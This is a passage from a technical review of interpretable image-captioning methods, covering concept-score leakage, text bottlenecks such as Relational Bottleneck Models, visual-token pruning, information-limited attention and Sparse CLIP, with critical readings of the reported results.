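Even if all visual information passes through the concept scores, those scores can carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose a captioner usually gives "dog" a score of 0.93 when there is one dog and 0.99 when there are two. The language model can learn to write "two dogs" whenever the score is above 0.96. A user who reads "dog 0.99" sees a confident detection and can't tell that the score also determines how many dogs the caption mentions.

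In the model of Wu and colleagues, the probability passed to the language model for an attribute could partly reflect how many objects are in the image. The model treats "bag" and "bags" as the same attribute and keeps the highest score from any region, so an image with more bags has more chances of a very high score. The researchers didn't test whether the language model used such differences.

A small example shows how complete leakage can be. Suppose an encoder summarises an image in two numbers, 0.6 and 0.2. A model computes a score for "striped" by adding them, which gives 0.8, and a score for "furry" by subtracting the second from the first, which gives 0.4. The next layer can recover both original numbers:

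(0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6 and (0.8 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.2.

It therefore has all the information the encoder had, whatever the two scores are called. The same is possible with hundreds of numbers if there are at least as many suitable concept scores. This helps explain why the classifiers Tapli and colleagues tested could work so well with random strings as concepts.

As a standard test, Tapli and colleagues recommend training the same model twice, once with a relevant concept list and once with an irrelevant one, such as Roman law terms for photographs of everyday objects. If accuracy hardly changes, the concept names are not restricting the model. To make the names matter, they put a nonlinear function inside the concept predictor so it can't merge with the answer layer into one linear step. They also train the predictor separately to match each image's similarity to the concept names. But the predictor's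 scores remain continuous, so some forms of leakage are still possible.

They also propose a way to check a concept list before training. It turns an image's concept scores into probabilities pₖ with a softmax and computes their entropy,

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

If four concepts have scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0, the entropy is 0.53. If all four scores are equal, it is 1.39, the maximum. A low average entropy suggests that a few concepts clearly apply to each image, while a high one suggests that the list is irrelevant. For classification, the researchers also average the scores within each class before computing entropy, because a concept may appear in many images without helping to identify the class. Entropy measures how selective the concepts are, not how much hidden information a trained model extracts from their scores.

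Checking whether the concept scores are roughly right doesn't detect leakage either. In an example with bird photographs, Lin and colleagues count a score as accurate if it is within 0.3 of the true value, so any score from 0.7 to 1 would count as accurate for a concept that is present. This is a reasonable test of whether the model recognised the concept, but the score could still carry other information by varying within that wide range.

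Researchers could run the same swap test on a captioner by retraining the language model of Wu and colleagues with 256 arbitrary image scores in place of the attributes. If CIDEr stayed near 94, the attribute names would explain little of the captions. They could also round each attribute score to 0 or 1 and retrain. A large drop in CIDEr would suggest that the language model had relied on the decimals, but some decimals reflect real uncertainty about the image, and rounding would remove that too.

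The object counts of Wang and colleagues and the labels in SG2Caps's graphs are discrete, which leaves much less room for hidden information. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, go further and classify an image from a generated caption alone, which they describe as free of leakage by construction. The classifier has no scores to exploit and no direct access to the image. But an unconstrained model writes the caption, so a reader can see the words the classification depends on without knowing how the model chose them.

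### Side channels

According to Tapli and colleagues, the designers of several concept-based classifiers added unnamed neurons that carry extra information to the answer and recover some of the lost accuracy. In these models, the displayed concepts explain only part of the answer.

The whole-image vector in SG2Caps works in the same way. It helped less when the readable part was better. Adding it to the plain graph labels raised CIDEr by 5.5 points, from 92.6 to 98.1, but the gain was only 2.2 points once the graph also had boxes, people's actions and more objects. Improving the concepts may therefore make a side channel less tempting, though each figure seems to come from a single training run.

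These gains measure how much a side channel helps, but captions can depend on it even when the gain is small. A language model might get "dog" from the unnamed vector even though the graph contains the same word, and a model trained without the vector would then score almost the same. A more direct test would keep one photograph's graph and replace its whole-image vector with another photograph's. If the caption began to mention objects from the other photograph, those words would be coming through the side channel. Swapping the graph and keeping the vector would test the readable route in the same way.

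## Captions written from text descriptions without access to the image

Yamaguchi and Nishida propose Relational Bottleneck Models (RBMs), which need no training, unlike the concept-based captioners in the last section. An existing vision-language model first lists a few relations from the image as text, such as "dog – catches – frisbee". The same model then writes the caption from this list, without the image or any image features, whereas several of the earlier captioners keep some image features alongside the concepts.

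### Why the image has to go

Many vision-language models can write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they answer. The text looks like an explanation, but the model still has the image when it answers and may ignore what it wrote. Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa (2025), in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. They replaced the model's text with text it had written for a different image and question. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model.

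| Input besides the question | Own text | Text for another image |
|---|---|---|
| Image and description | 41.08% | 41.88% |
| Image and scene graph | 44.54% | 44.35% |
| Description only | 40.15% | 7.40% |
| Scene graph only | 43.35% | 19.05% |

With the image present, swapping the text made almost no difference. Without it, accuracy collapsed.

Later results are mixed. In the 2025 study, the larger Gemma-3-12B also kept its accuracy when it had the image and the wrong description (41.75%, compared with 41.76%). When Yamaguchi and Nishida ran a similar test on the same model and dataset, accuracy fell from 24.64% to 4.50% even though the model still had the image. Different prompts or replacement texts may explain the disagreement. How much a model relies on its written reasoning apparently depends on the set-up, so users can't assume that it does. Removing the image ensures that visual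 information can reach the caption only through the text.

### From triplets to the next word

An RBM first prompts the model for up to K relations (usually five) that matter for the task. Each is a triplet of subject, predicate and object, and the model gives it an importance score between 0 and 1. For a question about a plate of food, one model listed "pancake – is located near – fork" with a score of 0.95, "pancake – is on – plate" with 0.90 and "pancake – has on top – butter" with 0.85.

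A softmax turns these scores into weights wₖ.

For every word of the caption, the model then computes a separate set of probabilities for each triplet rₖ. Each computation uses only that triplet, the instruction q and the words already written. The RBM combines the results with a formula called a product of experts:

p(oₜ | o₁ … oₜ₋₁, R, q) ∝ Πₖ p(oₜ | o₁ … oₜ₋₁, rₖ, q)^wₖ.

R is the whole list of triplets with their scores, and ∝ means the products still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

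In this example, which uses invented probabilities, a photograph shows a dog catching a frisbee and a woman holding an umbrella. The model lists "dog – catches – frisbee" with a score of 0.9 and "woman – holds – umbrella" with a score of 0.5, which gives weights of 0.60 and 0.40. The caption so far is "A", and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Given the dog triplet | Given the woman triplet | Weighted product |
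|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.70^0.60 × 0.02^0.40 = 0.17 |
| woman | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02^0.60 × 0.70^0.40 = 0.08 |
| photo | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28^0.60 × 0.28^0.40 = 0.28 |

The RBM outputs "photo", with a probability of about 0.53 after rescaling, although neither triplet favours that word. A weighted average would have produced "dog", with 0.43 against 0.29 for "woman" and 0.28 for "photo". Yamaguchi and Nishida compare the product to a logical AND, because a word needs support from every triplet. The product suits a question with one answer that every triplet supports. In a caption, different triplets often describe different parts of the scene, so the product may favour general words that fit all of them. The researchers didn't test for this effect.

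The importance scores can do little to prevent this because they lie between 0 and 1, so the softmax can give one triplet at most e¹/e⁰, or about 2.7, times the weight of another. If the model had given the dog triplet a score of 1 and the woman triplet a score of 0, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27, and "photo" would still rank just above "dog" (0.28 against 0.27). A triplet that the model scores as irrelevant can therefore still block a word, and a user has to delete the triplet to remove its effect. In the pancake example, the three weights are nearly equal, at 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32.

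It is therefore surprising that the scores had such a large effect on accuracy in a test of Qwen3-VL-8B on 100 GQA questions. Accuracy was 53% with the model's own scores, 46% with the scores shuffled among the triplets and 38% with equal weights. The sample is small. Assuming independent results, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference is about 1 to 29 points, and the interval for the 7-point difference includes zero.

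The same test included a simpler method that gave the model all the triplets in one prompt, still without the image. Its accuracy was 59%, 6 points higher than the RBM's. That difference could also be due to chance, but the result shows that a text bottleneck doesn't need a product of experts. The product adds a separate, weighted contribution from each triplet.

### Caption scores with three models

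Yamaguchi and Nishida tested captioning on MS COCO with three open vision-language models. The unconstrained model writes the caption directly from the image. With chain-of-thought, the model writes its reasoning first and keeps the image. The concept-list baseline lists up to 10 concepts and then writes the caption from them without the image. These are the CIDEr scores:

| Method | Image available for the caption | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma3-12B | InternVL3.5-8B |
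|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | yes | 21.02 | 33.14 | 52.93 |
| Chain-of-thought | yes | 3.08 | 19.49 | 51.70 |
| Concept list | no | 14.43 | 9.10 | 10.32 |
| RBM | no | 20.83 | 18.94 | 18.96 |

The RBM beats the concept list by 6.4 points with Qwen3-VL, 9.8 with Gemma3 and 8.6 with InternVL3.5. But it scores below the unconstrained model with all three, by 0.2 points (1%), 14.2 points (43%) and 34.0 points (64%) respectively. It scores 17.8 points higher than chain-of-thought with Qwen3-VL, about the same with Gemma3 (0.6 points lower) and 32.7 points lower with InternVL3.5.

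An RBM is a better text bottleneck than a plain concept list on this measure, but it appears to caption about as well as the unconstrained model in only one of the three comparisons. Yamaguchi and Nishida acknowledge the loss and say that discarding fine visual detail is particularly harmful in tasks such as captioning. The advantage over the concept list may not come from the triplets alone, because the two methods also differ in their maximum number of entries and in how they combine those entries.

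Every method uses the same trained weights, so differences in training data or training runs can't explain the gaps between their scores. The scores are harder to interpret than the gaps. They are far below those of the small captioners that Bartosiewicz and Iwanowski trained on the same dataset, but those captioners had learned to write in the style of the references. A general-purpose model may write a longer caption in different words, which lowers CIDEr.

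The chain-of-thought result for Qwen3-VL supports this reading. Its CIDEr of 3.08 can't be due to missing visual information, since the model still had the image. The form of the output probably caused much of the drop. The near-tie between the RBM and the unconstrained Qwen3-VL is therefore weak evidence that five triplets preserve the information a caption needs. The RBM may have lost details but offset the effect on its score by writing shorter captions.

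The InternVL3.5 result points more clearly to lost information. Chain-of-thought, which also writes text first but keeps the image, lowered the score by only 1.2 points. But part of the RBM's larger loss may still come from the wording that the product of experts favours. The paper reports neither caption lengths nor human ratings of the captions. Counting hallucinated and omitted objects in captions of equal length would show much better what the bottleneck removes.

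### Who rated the triplets

Yamaguchi and Nishida had a language model, GPT-5-mini, rate the triplets from 1 to 5 for faithfulness (whether the claims about the scene are accurate), relevance to the question and coverage of the evidence. The ratings cover GQA and MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. Nobody rated the triplets the models wrote for captions.

Averaged over the three criteria, the RBMs scored between 3.15 and 3.51 on GQA and between 2.57 and 3.27 on MMMU-Pro. The concept lists scored between 1.34 and 1.68. In direct comparisons, GPT-5-mini chose the triplets more than 90% of the time. As a check, two people rated 100 GQA examples. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with GPT-5-mini's, and their choices matched its choices in 96% of cases.

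The triplets are easier to use as evidence than isolated concepts, but their ratings are still mediocre. The RBMs' average faithfulness scores ranged from 2.49 to 3.61, on a scale where 3 means that some claims are correct but there are notable inaccuracies. A caption that follows an inaccurate triplet will repeat its mistake.

The faithfulness ratings may also measure something other than accuracy. The published instructions to GPT-5-mini, the judge, contain the question, the predicted answer and the triplets but don't mention an image, so it is unclear whether it could check the triplets against the photograph. In the test on 100 questions, the average faithfulness rating fell from 3.52 to 3.05 when the researchers replaced the product of experts with a single prompt. That change affects the answer but not the triplets, and the ratings for relevance and coverage stayed the same. The same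 triplets may have received lower faithfulness ratings because they seemed less plausible beside a different answer.

### What the list explains and what it leaves open

The caption can use only the visual information in the list, and experiments on GQA show that the list's content affects the model's answers. With Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing the RBM's triplets with triplets from other questions lowered accuracy from 54.98% to 12.39%, while replacing them with triplets from the stronger model Gemini 3 Flash raised it to 59.34%. The researchers didn't report the same test for captions, but a user could easily edit a triplet and see whether the caption changes to match.

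How the model arrives at its triplets remains hidden. If it captions an image of a woman on a horse "a man rides a horse", the list may show that the mistake was already in the triplet "man – rides – horse", but not whether the model misread the rider's face or associated riders with men. The model is also instructed to list relations that help with the answer, so it could in effect settle on an answer from the image first and then list only the triplets that support it.

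The importance scores are the model's own estimates. Yamaguchi and Nishida note that such estimates are often poorly calibrated and use them only as a rough ranking. Evidence from other tasks suggests that even the ranking may be unreliable. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested whether the text-only model Llama-3.1-70B could identify which of several documents would change its answer most if removed. The model was right for only 26% of 200 questions. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) reports a similar problem with two vision-language models, which predicted how their answers would change if they lost one of their inputs. The answers changed more than the models had predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons and less in only 4.

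In an RBM, the scores do affect the output because they set the weights, but a weight is a poor measure of influence. In the example with the dog and the umbrella, the woman triplet had the lower weight but kept "dog" out of the caption. Deleting one triplet at a time and comparing the captions would measure influence more directly.

The language model can also add details that aren't in the list. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details, such as licence plate numbers, more than 60% of the time. The language model in an RBM is in a similar position when it writes a caption, because it has an instruction about an image and only a few words of evidence. The triplets may restrain it, but nobody seems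 to have measured how often captions written this way contain invented details.

The product of experts doesn't filter out such details if every triplet leads to the same guess. After "a dog catches a frisbee in the", the model might give "park" a probability of 0.6 whichever triplet it receives. The weighted product is then also 0.6, even if the photograph shows a beach. The list of triplets does make an unsupported detail easy to find, because if "park" is in the caption and nothing like it is in the triplets, the language model added it. With chain-of-thought, a reader couldn't be sure of this, because the word might have come from the image.

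### What is lost when an image becomes text

The Caption Bottleneck Models of Cagliyan and colleagues classify an image from generated captions alone, which are less restrictive than triplets. For most datasets, a vision-language model writes five captions per image, prompted for details such as colour, shape and texture. A program then removes the names of classes and related groups from the captions, so the classifier has to rely on the description.

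These results measure classification accuracy, not caption quality. On photographs of food, the method reached 93.68%, slightly above the 92.62% of HybridCBM, a strong concept-based classifier that uses image features. It trailed HybridCBM on birds (76.92% against 84.25%) and by more on flowers (84.23% against 99.23%). This suggests that relying on text reduces accuracy most when similar classes differ in fine visual details. However, the two classifiers use different image encoders, which may account for part of the gaps. Removing class names also discards information that an ordinary caption could include, though writing five captions preserves more than writing one would.

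Cagliyan and colleagues also tested whether editing the text changes the answer. For the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong, they added one phrase typical of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy on birds rose from 41.7% to 55.5%, with similar gains on two other datasets. The text clearly influences the answer, but choosing the phrase required knowing the correct class in advance.

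Kodathala and Vunnam (2025), in *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, measured the loss by turning the text back into an image. They generated 150 images from short prompts, had Gemini 2.5 Flash describe each one, and generated a second image from the description. Then they compared the two images. On LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference, 99.3% of the pairs were above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for substantial degradation. On SSIM, which compares local structure, 91.5% were below the threshold for good preservation. Colours survived better, with only 19.9% of pairs beyond the threshold. (These percentages fit 141 pairs rather than 150, so the researchers may have left some out.)

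These figures overstate what the descriptions lost. An image generator produces a different picture each time, even from the same text, and if it puts a dog on the other side of the lawn, SSIM can drop sharply even though the description is no worse. Generating two images from each description would show how much difference comes from the generator alone, but the study has no such control. It also has no ratings of the descriptions as captions.

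Question answering gives a more useful estimate. For *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images and compared answers based on the image with answers based on a caption alone. GPT-5 answered almost 98% correctly from the images, but accuracy was about 9 points lower when the answers were based on its captions. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the loss was 4.9 points on shopping pages, 12.1 on everyday photographs and 17.0 on scenes for robots. Part of the loss may come from the change of model, because each vision-language model answered from the images itself, while a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered from all the captions.

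Captions can omit small but important details. *Read Before You Use* (2026) reports a test of 245 stored items whose images contained enough information to answer a question. When captions replaced the images, only 60.8% of the items were still sufficient with captions from GPT-4o-mini, and 67.3% with captions from Qwen3-VL-4B. In one case, the captions described a whiteboard but left out that some of its dates were crossed out.

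Longer text preserves much more, up to a point. When Yang and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions instead of very short captions, the average length rose from 21 to 317 words and scores rose by 33.8 points. A further increase to 471 words added only 0.35 points. When the prompt listed the aspects to cover, models tended to fill in the list mechanically, and scores averaged 10.8 points lower than for the long descriptions.

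Five triplets contain about as many words as one of the very short captions, and their format is even more rigid. That may be enough for a ten-word MS COCO caption, but probably not for a detailed description. Allowing more triplets may not help, since Yamaguchi and Nishida found no improvement beyond four or five on their 100 GQA questions. They suspect the extra triplets were often inaccurate or irrelevant, and that the product of experts made this worse because every additional triplet can block a word. But a question about a photograph may depend on only one or two relations, so the best number of triplets for a long caption could be higher.

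## Restricting the visual features: fewer vectors, fewer bits, fewer active features

A text bottleneck removes the visual features altogether. Researchers have also tried milder constraints that keep these features but limit the number of vectors the vision encoder passes on, the amount of information those vectors can carry, or the number of features active for any one image. These limits make the model easier to interpret only if a person can tell where the remaining information came from or what it represents.

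### One vector for the whole image

The narrowest channel is a single vector, which is all the language model in Show and Tell received. In *When Better Eyes Lead to Blindness*, Gupta (2025) gave a captioner of this kind a stronger vision encoder and found that its captions got worse. The encoder averages a grid of vectors into one, and a recurrent network writes the caption from that average. The table shows three of the versions Gupta trained on Flickr8k, a set of about 8,000 photographs.

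| Encoder | Image input to the captioner | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | one average vector | 17.2 | 36.1 |
| EfficientNetV2B3 | one average vector | 9.1 | 17.5 |
| EfficientNetV2B3 | attention over 100 vectors | 20.2 | 38.1 |

Using EfficientNetV2B3 nearly halved BLEU-4, even though it is the more accurate image classifier. Gupta concludes that a single vector can't hold the richer detail from a better encoder, and that attention solved the problem by giving the captioner access to the whole grid.

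A narrow channel could explain why a better encoder doesn't improve the captions, but not why it makes them so much worse. Averaging discards the positions of objects with either encoder, and the two averages are similar in size (2,048 and 1,536 numbers). The training settings may have been poorly suited to the new encoder, and Gupta reports no repeated runs. The version with attention also has an extra recurrent network that mixes information among the 100 vectors, so attention may not explain all of the recovery.

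A larger encoder can lower caption scores even without a single-vector channel. Bartosiewicz and Iwanowski used attention in all their captioners. With soft attention, their largest encoder, Regnet, had a CIDEr of 92.7, against 104.8 for the smaller ResNet-101. But with each of the other three types of attention, Regnet was the best of the seven encoders. Bartosiewicz and Iwanowski attribute such reversals to a mismatch between encoder and attention, and a mismatch could explain Gupta's result equally well.

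Gupta also shows that two single-vector captioners, the one with EfficientNetV2B3 and an earlier one with InceptionV3, called a giraffe a dog, while a version with attention named it correctly. But Flickr8k contains hardly any giraffes, and Gupta trained the attention version on the much larger MS COCO, so the training data alone could explain the difference.

A single average vector is harder to read than a grid because nobody can tell which region contributed which part of it. TAB also passes on very few vectors, but it is readable because its attention map shows the weights that produced them.

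### Captions from fewer patch vectors

Large vision-language models usually receive hundreds of patch vectors per image. Much of the research on reducing that number aims to save computation, but it also shows how captions change as the model receives fewer vectors.

One approach is to discard patches. *Vision Token Pruning via Query-Vision Interaction Decomposition* (2026) proposes a method called QViD, which needs no training. In the third layer of the language model, it computes how well each word of the instruction matches each patch, using the same queries and keys as attention. It then breaks this table of matches down into up to 16 main patterns per head and scores patch j by how strongly it takes part in them:

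sⱼ = (1/H) Σₕ Σₖ (Vⱼₖ⁽ʰ⁾)².

H is the number of heads, and Vⱼₖ⁽ʰ⁾ is the entry for patch j in pattern k of head h. The highest-scoring patches continue to the later layers. With 64 patches, QViD retained 91% of the full model's performance on five benchmarks, compared with 70% for a simpler rule that keeps the patches with the strongest raw matches.

The table shows CIDEr on MS COCO, multiplied by 100, for LLaVA-1.5-7B with QViD and with an earlier pruning method, V²Drop.

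| Patches kept | QViD | V²Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 576 (all) | 108.7 | 108.7 |
| 192 | 102.8 | 99.5 |
| 128 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| 64 | 78.2 | 59.1 |

With QViD, keeping a third of the patches lowered the score by 5%, and keeping a ninth lowered it by 28%. The loss was much smaller on tests with short answers. With 64 patches, overall accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of questions that test for hallucination, was 47.8%, compared with 47.9% for the full model. A question usually depends on a few regions of the image, and the pruning method can use the question to look for them. An instruction to describe the image gives much less information about which regions to keep.

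Another approach is to merge patches and retrain the model. *Delta-LLaVA* (2025) replaces the network that connects the vision encoder to the language model with one that outputs fewer vectors. The paper compares it with FastV, which discards patches without retraining. These are CIDEr scores for the 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of photographs:

| Vectors | NoCaps, Delta-LLaVA | NoCaps, FastV | Flickr30k, Delta-LLaVA | Flickr30k, FastV |
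|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| 144 | 102.6 | 99.7 | 72.1 | 67.5 |
| 64 | 101.4 | 99.2 | 70.6 | 67.0 |
| 16 | 98.9 | 96.4 | 67.9 | 66.1 |
| 4 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| 1 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 57.7 | 57.7 |

Delta-LLaVA's captions from 144 merged vectors scored higher than the ordinary LLaVA model's captions from all 576, but this doesn't show that merging improves captions, because the two models also have different connecting networks. The paper doesn't report the matched baseline, which would be a version of Delta-LLaVA that passes on all 576 vectors.

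The last two rows are suspicious because two very different methods would rarely give scores that match to the first decimal in three of four cases and differ by 0.1 in the fourth. The paper also claims that FastV declines more sharply at these settings, but its table doesn't support this. With the 13-billion-parameter model, FastV was slightly ahead in three of the four comparisons.

The two studies also report very different losses. Keeping 64 patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered CIDEr by 28% with QViD but by only about 1% with FastV. The datasets differ, but all have short captions of everyday photographs, so the choice of dataset seems unlikely to explain such a gap. In both studies, captions get clearly worse once very few vectors remain.

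A display of the 64 squares that a pruned model kept may not show all the visual information behind its caption. Both pruning methods discard patches only after they have passed through the whole vision encoder and the first layers of the language model. By then, information from a discarded patch may have moved into a remaining patch or into the words of the instruction. This would help explain how a model with one remaining patch could still write a reasonable caption. Researchers could test for such leakage by greying out the discarded squares in the photograph and running the model again. A substantial change in the caption would indicate that the model had used information missing from the display.

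Merged vectors are even harder to trace to image regions. *VisCo* (2026) compresses an image into a few "memory tokens" and shows a detailed caption that the model wrote from just one of them, though this is a single, unscored example. An illustration of where the first four memory tokens get their information highlights 175 patches, which is too many to show which region a particular word came from.

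### Limiting the information that moves between patches

Counting vectors is a crude way to measure how much information a channel carries, because one vector can carry a little or a lot. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, measures and limits the information directly. The study covers only image classification, but it addresses a problem with attention maps in captioners: each patch's vector also contains information from elsewhere in the image.

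In a vision transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information from one patch to another. Each head computes an update for each patch, and the layer adds it to the patch's vector. Murphy inserts a small network that turns this update into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of several numbers. The model samples each number from a normal distribution with its mean and standard deviation, and a second small network turns the numbers back into an update. Without random sampling, a single number could carry an unlimited amount of information in its decimals.

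The training loss adds a price for information to the usual classification loss:

L = L_cls + β Σ KL(N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1)).

The sum covers all patches, heads and layers. For each number drawn, the penalty is

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

| Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.32 |

In the first row, the number is drawn from the same random noise whatever the image shows, so it carries no information and the penalty is zero. Moving the mean away from 0 or reducing the noise makes different images easier to distinguish and raises the penalty. The penalty is measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. The average penalty is an upper limit on the information that gets through. The constant β sets how heavily each nat is penalized, so a high β leaves only the most useful information.

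Murphy trained a small transformer with 36 heads on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes. Averaged over three training runs, accuracy was 69.2% without attention, when each patch contributed to the answer independently, and 78.2% for the unmodified model. Allowing about one nat of information for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points above the model without attention, and about one nat per patch added another 2 points. Over much of the range, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the information. Even with β at 0, the modified model was up to a point less accurate than the unmodified one, so the added networks themselves seem to lower accuracy slightly.

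When set tightly, this constraint makes a model easier to interpret. With β at 10, only one of the 36 heads transmitted anything, and 99% of patches received less than half a nat. That head seemed to mark patches that resemble others in the same image. To test this, Murphy copied a randomly chosen patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in an image. The head's output moved further with more copies. The same kind of head appeared in all three training runs.

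Interpretation became harder as β fell and more heads became active, from 4 at a β of 4 to 14 at a β of 1 and 36 at a β of 0.01. Murphy acknowledges a wide gap between the few heads that can be interpreted and the dense communication in models that come close to full accuracy. A map of the penalty shows how much information each patch received from elsewhere, but not what the information was or where it came from.

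In a captioner, such an encoder could make a later attention map more trustworthy. If patches exchanged almost no information, a high weight on the dog patch would mean that the word drew on that part of the photograph. The 9-point accuracy gap is a poor guide to the loss in caption quality, because a classifier can do well by adding up evidence from separate patches, while a caption has to state who is doing what to whom. The language model could recover some of these relations by combining the patches itself, but no one seems to have tested this. The accuracy loss also varies between classification tasks, and it was much larger when Saralajew and colleagues limited bird features to small patches.

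The same technique might reduce leakage through concept scores. If a captioner used "dog 0.93" for one dog and "dog 0.99" for two, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would make those scores hard to tell apart, but it would still be easy to tell whether a dog was present.

### Sparse CLIP

In Sparse CLIP, Qin and colleagues limit how many features are active at once. Ordinary CLIP describes an image with a list of numbers that are nearly all nonzero and have no individual meaning. Sparse CLIP enlarges the output of each encoder's last layer from 768 numbers to 55,296 (72 times as many) and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The model is still trained to match images with texts.

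This task doesn't directly require zeros, but they appear when negative numbers aren't allowed. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of 0 although neither contains a zero. Without negative numbers, two vectors can have a similarity of 0 only when no feature is active in both. To separate a photograph of a dog from a caption about a car, the encoders therefore have to use different features for them, and each image ends up with only a few active features.

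Both changes are necessary. In tests with a smaller model, ReLU alone lowered classification accuracy, while a larger output without ReLU brought no improvement and left every feature active. Penalising active features or keeping only the 512 strongest is more direct, but both methods produced less accurate models than ReLU did. Qin and colleagues suggest that these methods remove features too early in training, before the model has learned which ones it needs.

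They then trained two full-size versions on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. The versions have different limits on how sharply the loss distinguishes similarities, which also affects the number of active features. The table compares them with an ordinary CLIP model. Zero-shot classification means choosing a class by comparing the image with the class names, without further training. Retrieval means finding the right image for an MS COCO caption, or the right caption for an image, and the table shows how often the right one came first.

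| Model | Active features | Zero-shot classification | Image retrieval | Text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100% | 75.1% | 45.5% | 62.7% |
| Sparse | 0.66% | 75.6% | 43.7% | 59.9% |
| Sparse+ | 0.47% | 75.1% | 41.8% | 57.0% |

The average gain in classification accuracy depends on one of the six test sets, ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that mislead classifiers. Accuracy rose by 4.1 points on that set. Without it, the average would have fallen slightly, from 76.6% to 76.4%. Accuracy fell on three of the six sets, including the standard ImageNet set (from 78.0% to 77.1%).

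The enlarged layer also adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and Qin and colleagues do not establish whether the gains come from the extra parameters or from the sparse features. An ordinary CLIP model with an equally large encoder would be a better baseline.

### Main subjects and the rest of the scene

Retrieval got worse in both directions, and the drop was about twice as large in the sparser version. Qin and colleagues suggest that sparse features, together with the limit in the loss, make the model focus on the main subject of an image. A class name usually refers to that subject, while an MS COCO caption often mentions several things. This explanation fits another of their tests, in which accuracy at classifying single objects inside marked boxes rose from 53.3% for ordinary CLIP to 55.5% and 56.0% for the two sparse versions.

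If the explanation is right, it matters more for captioning than the gain in classification does. In a photograph of a dog catching a frisbee while a woman watches from a bench, the features for "dog" might stay active and those for "bench" become inactive. The language model would then have no reliable way to mention the bench. Coverage would be a better test for such omissions than CHAIR.

The explanation is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by comparing retrieval for images with one object and with several, or by checking whether the features for smaller objects are missing. They would also need to vary the number of active features without changing the limit in the loss, since either could be responsible.

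Qin and colleagues connected their encoders to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained the combination on 2.5 million questions and answers about images. They tested it on four sets of questions but did not measure caption quality. The Sparse version scored higher than the ordinary encoder on three of the four sets, and Sparse+ on two. One set, POPE, consists of questions about whether particular objects are in an image, so a severe loss of secondary objects would probably have lowered its score. Sparse scored 82.0 on POPE and Sparse+ 80.7, compared with 80.8 for the ordinary encoder. This is mildly reassuring, but POPE's questions name the object to look for, and a captioning model has to pick out objects without that help.

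The problem may also be less severe for a language model than for retrieval, which uses one vector for the whole image. Qin and colleagues don't specify whether their language model receives that vector or one sparse vector per patch. If it receives one per patch, the patches covering the bench could have their own active features.

### Can people read the sparse features?

Sparse CLIP's features don't come with names, but its text encoder helps find names for them. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and 80,000 photographs through the image encoder, then listed the words and images that activated each feature most. For most features the two lists matched, so a feature that responds to the word "dog" also responds to pictures of dogs.

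The features' names can be incomplete or misleading. One feature responds to both dog roses and rose hips. Another responds to the word "conjunctivitis" and to pictures of eye make-up, so a user who relied on its name could mistake a cosmetics advertisement for a medical photograph.

An average image also activates between about 280 and 470 features, depending on the version and the set of photographs, which is a lot to read. The constraint isn't especially tight, since the choice of which 365 of the 55,296 features are active could alone convey about 3,200 bits, before counting how active each feature is. Sparse CLIP therefore does more to separate the information into meaningful parts than to reduce it.

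Editing the features changes what the language model writes. In one test, Qin and colleagues asked the model to name the main subject of each of 50,000 photographs. They zeroed the features most closely linked to the right answer and increased those linked to another class chosen at random. The answers moved away from the original class and towards the new one. Changing one or two features worked well, but strong changes to many features often produced abnormally long, broken answers. The researchers don't report a comparison with randomly chosen features and didn't test whether an edit changes one detail of a caption and leaves the rest intact.

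### Sparse autoencoders added after training

A sparse autoencoder can extract similar features from a model that is already trained. This small network converts a vector from the model into a much longer one with few active features, then reconstructs the original vector from those features. It is trained to make the reconstruction accurate, while the rest of the model stays unchanged.

Using the autoencoder only to inspect the model doesn't change the output, and the features serve as a post-hoc explanation. The autoencoder becomes a constraint only when the later layers receive its reconstruction in place of the original vector. Qin and colleagues measured the effect of this substitution for Prisma, an existing autoencoder, in a smaller CLIP model. Average zero-shot accuracy fell from 57.5% to 56.6%, and accuracy on fine distinctions, such as between types of aircraft, fell from 71.1%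 to 69.5%.

Sparse CLIP had no such loss on average, but the two results come from models that differ in size and training data, and Prisma's autoencoder was trained only on ImageNet photographs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training with sparse features is always better than adding them later.

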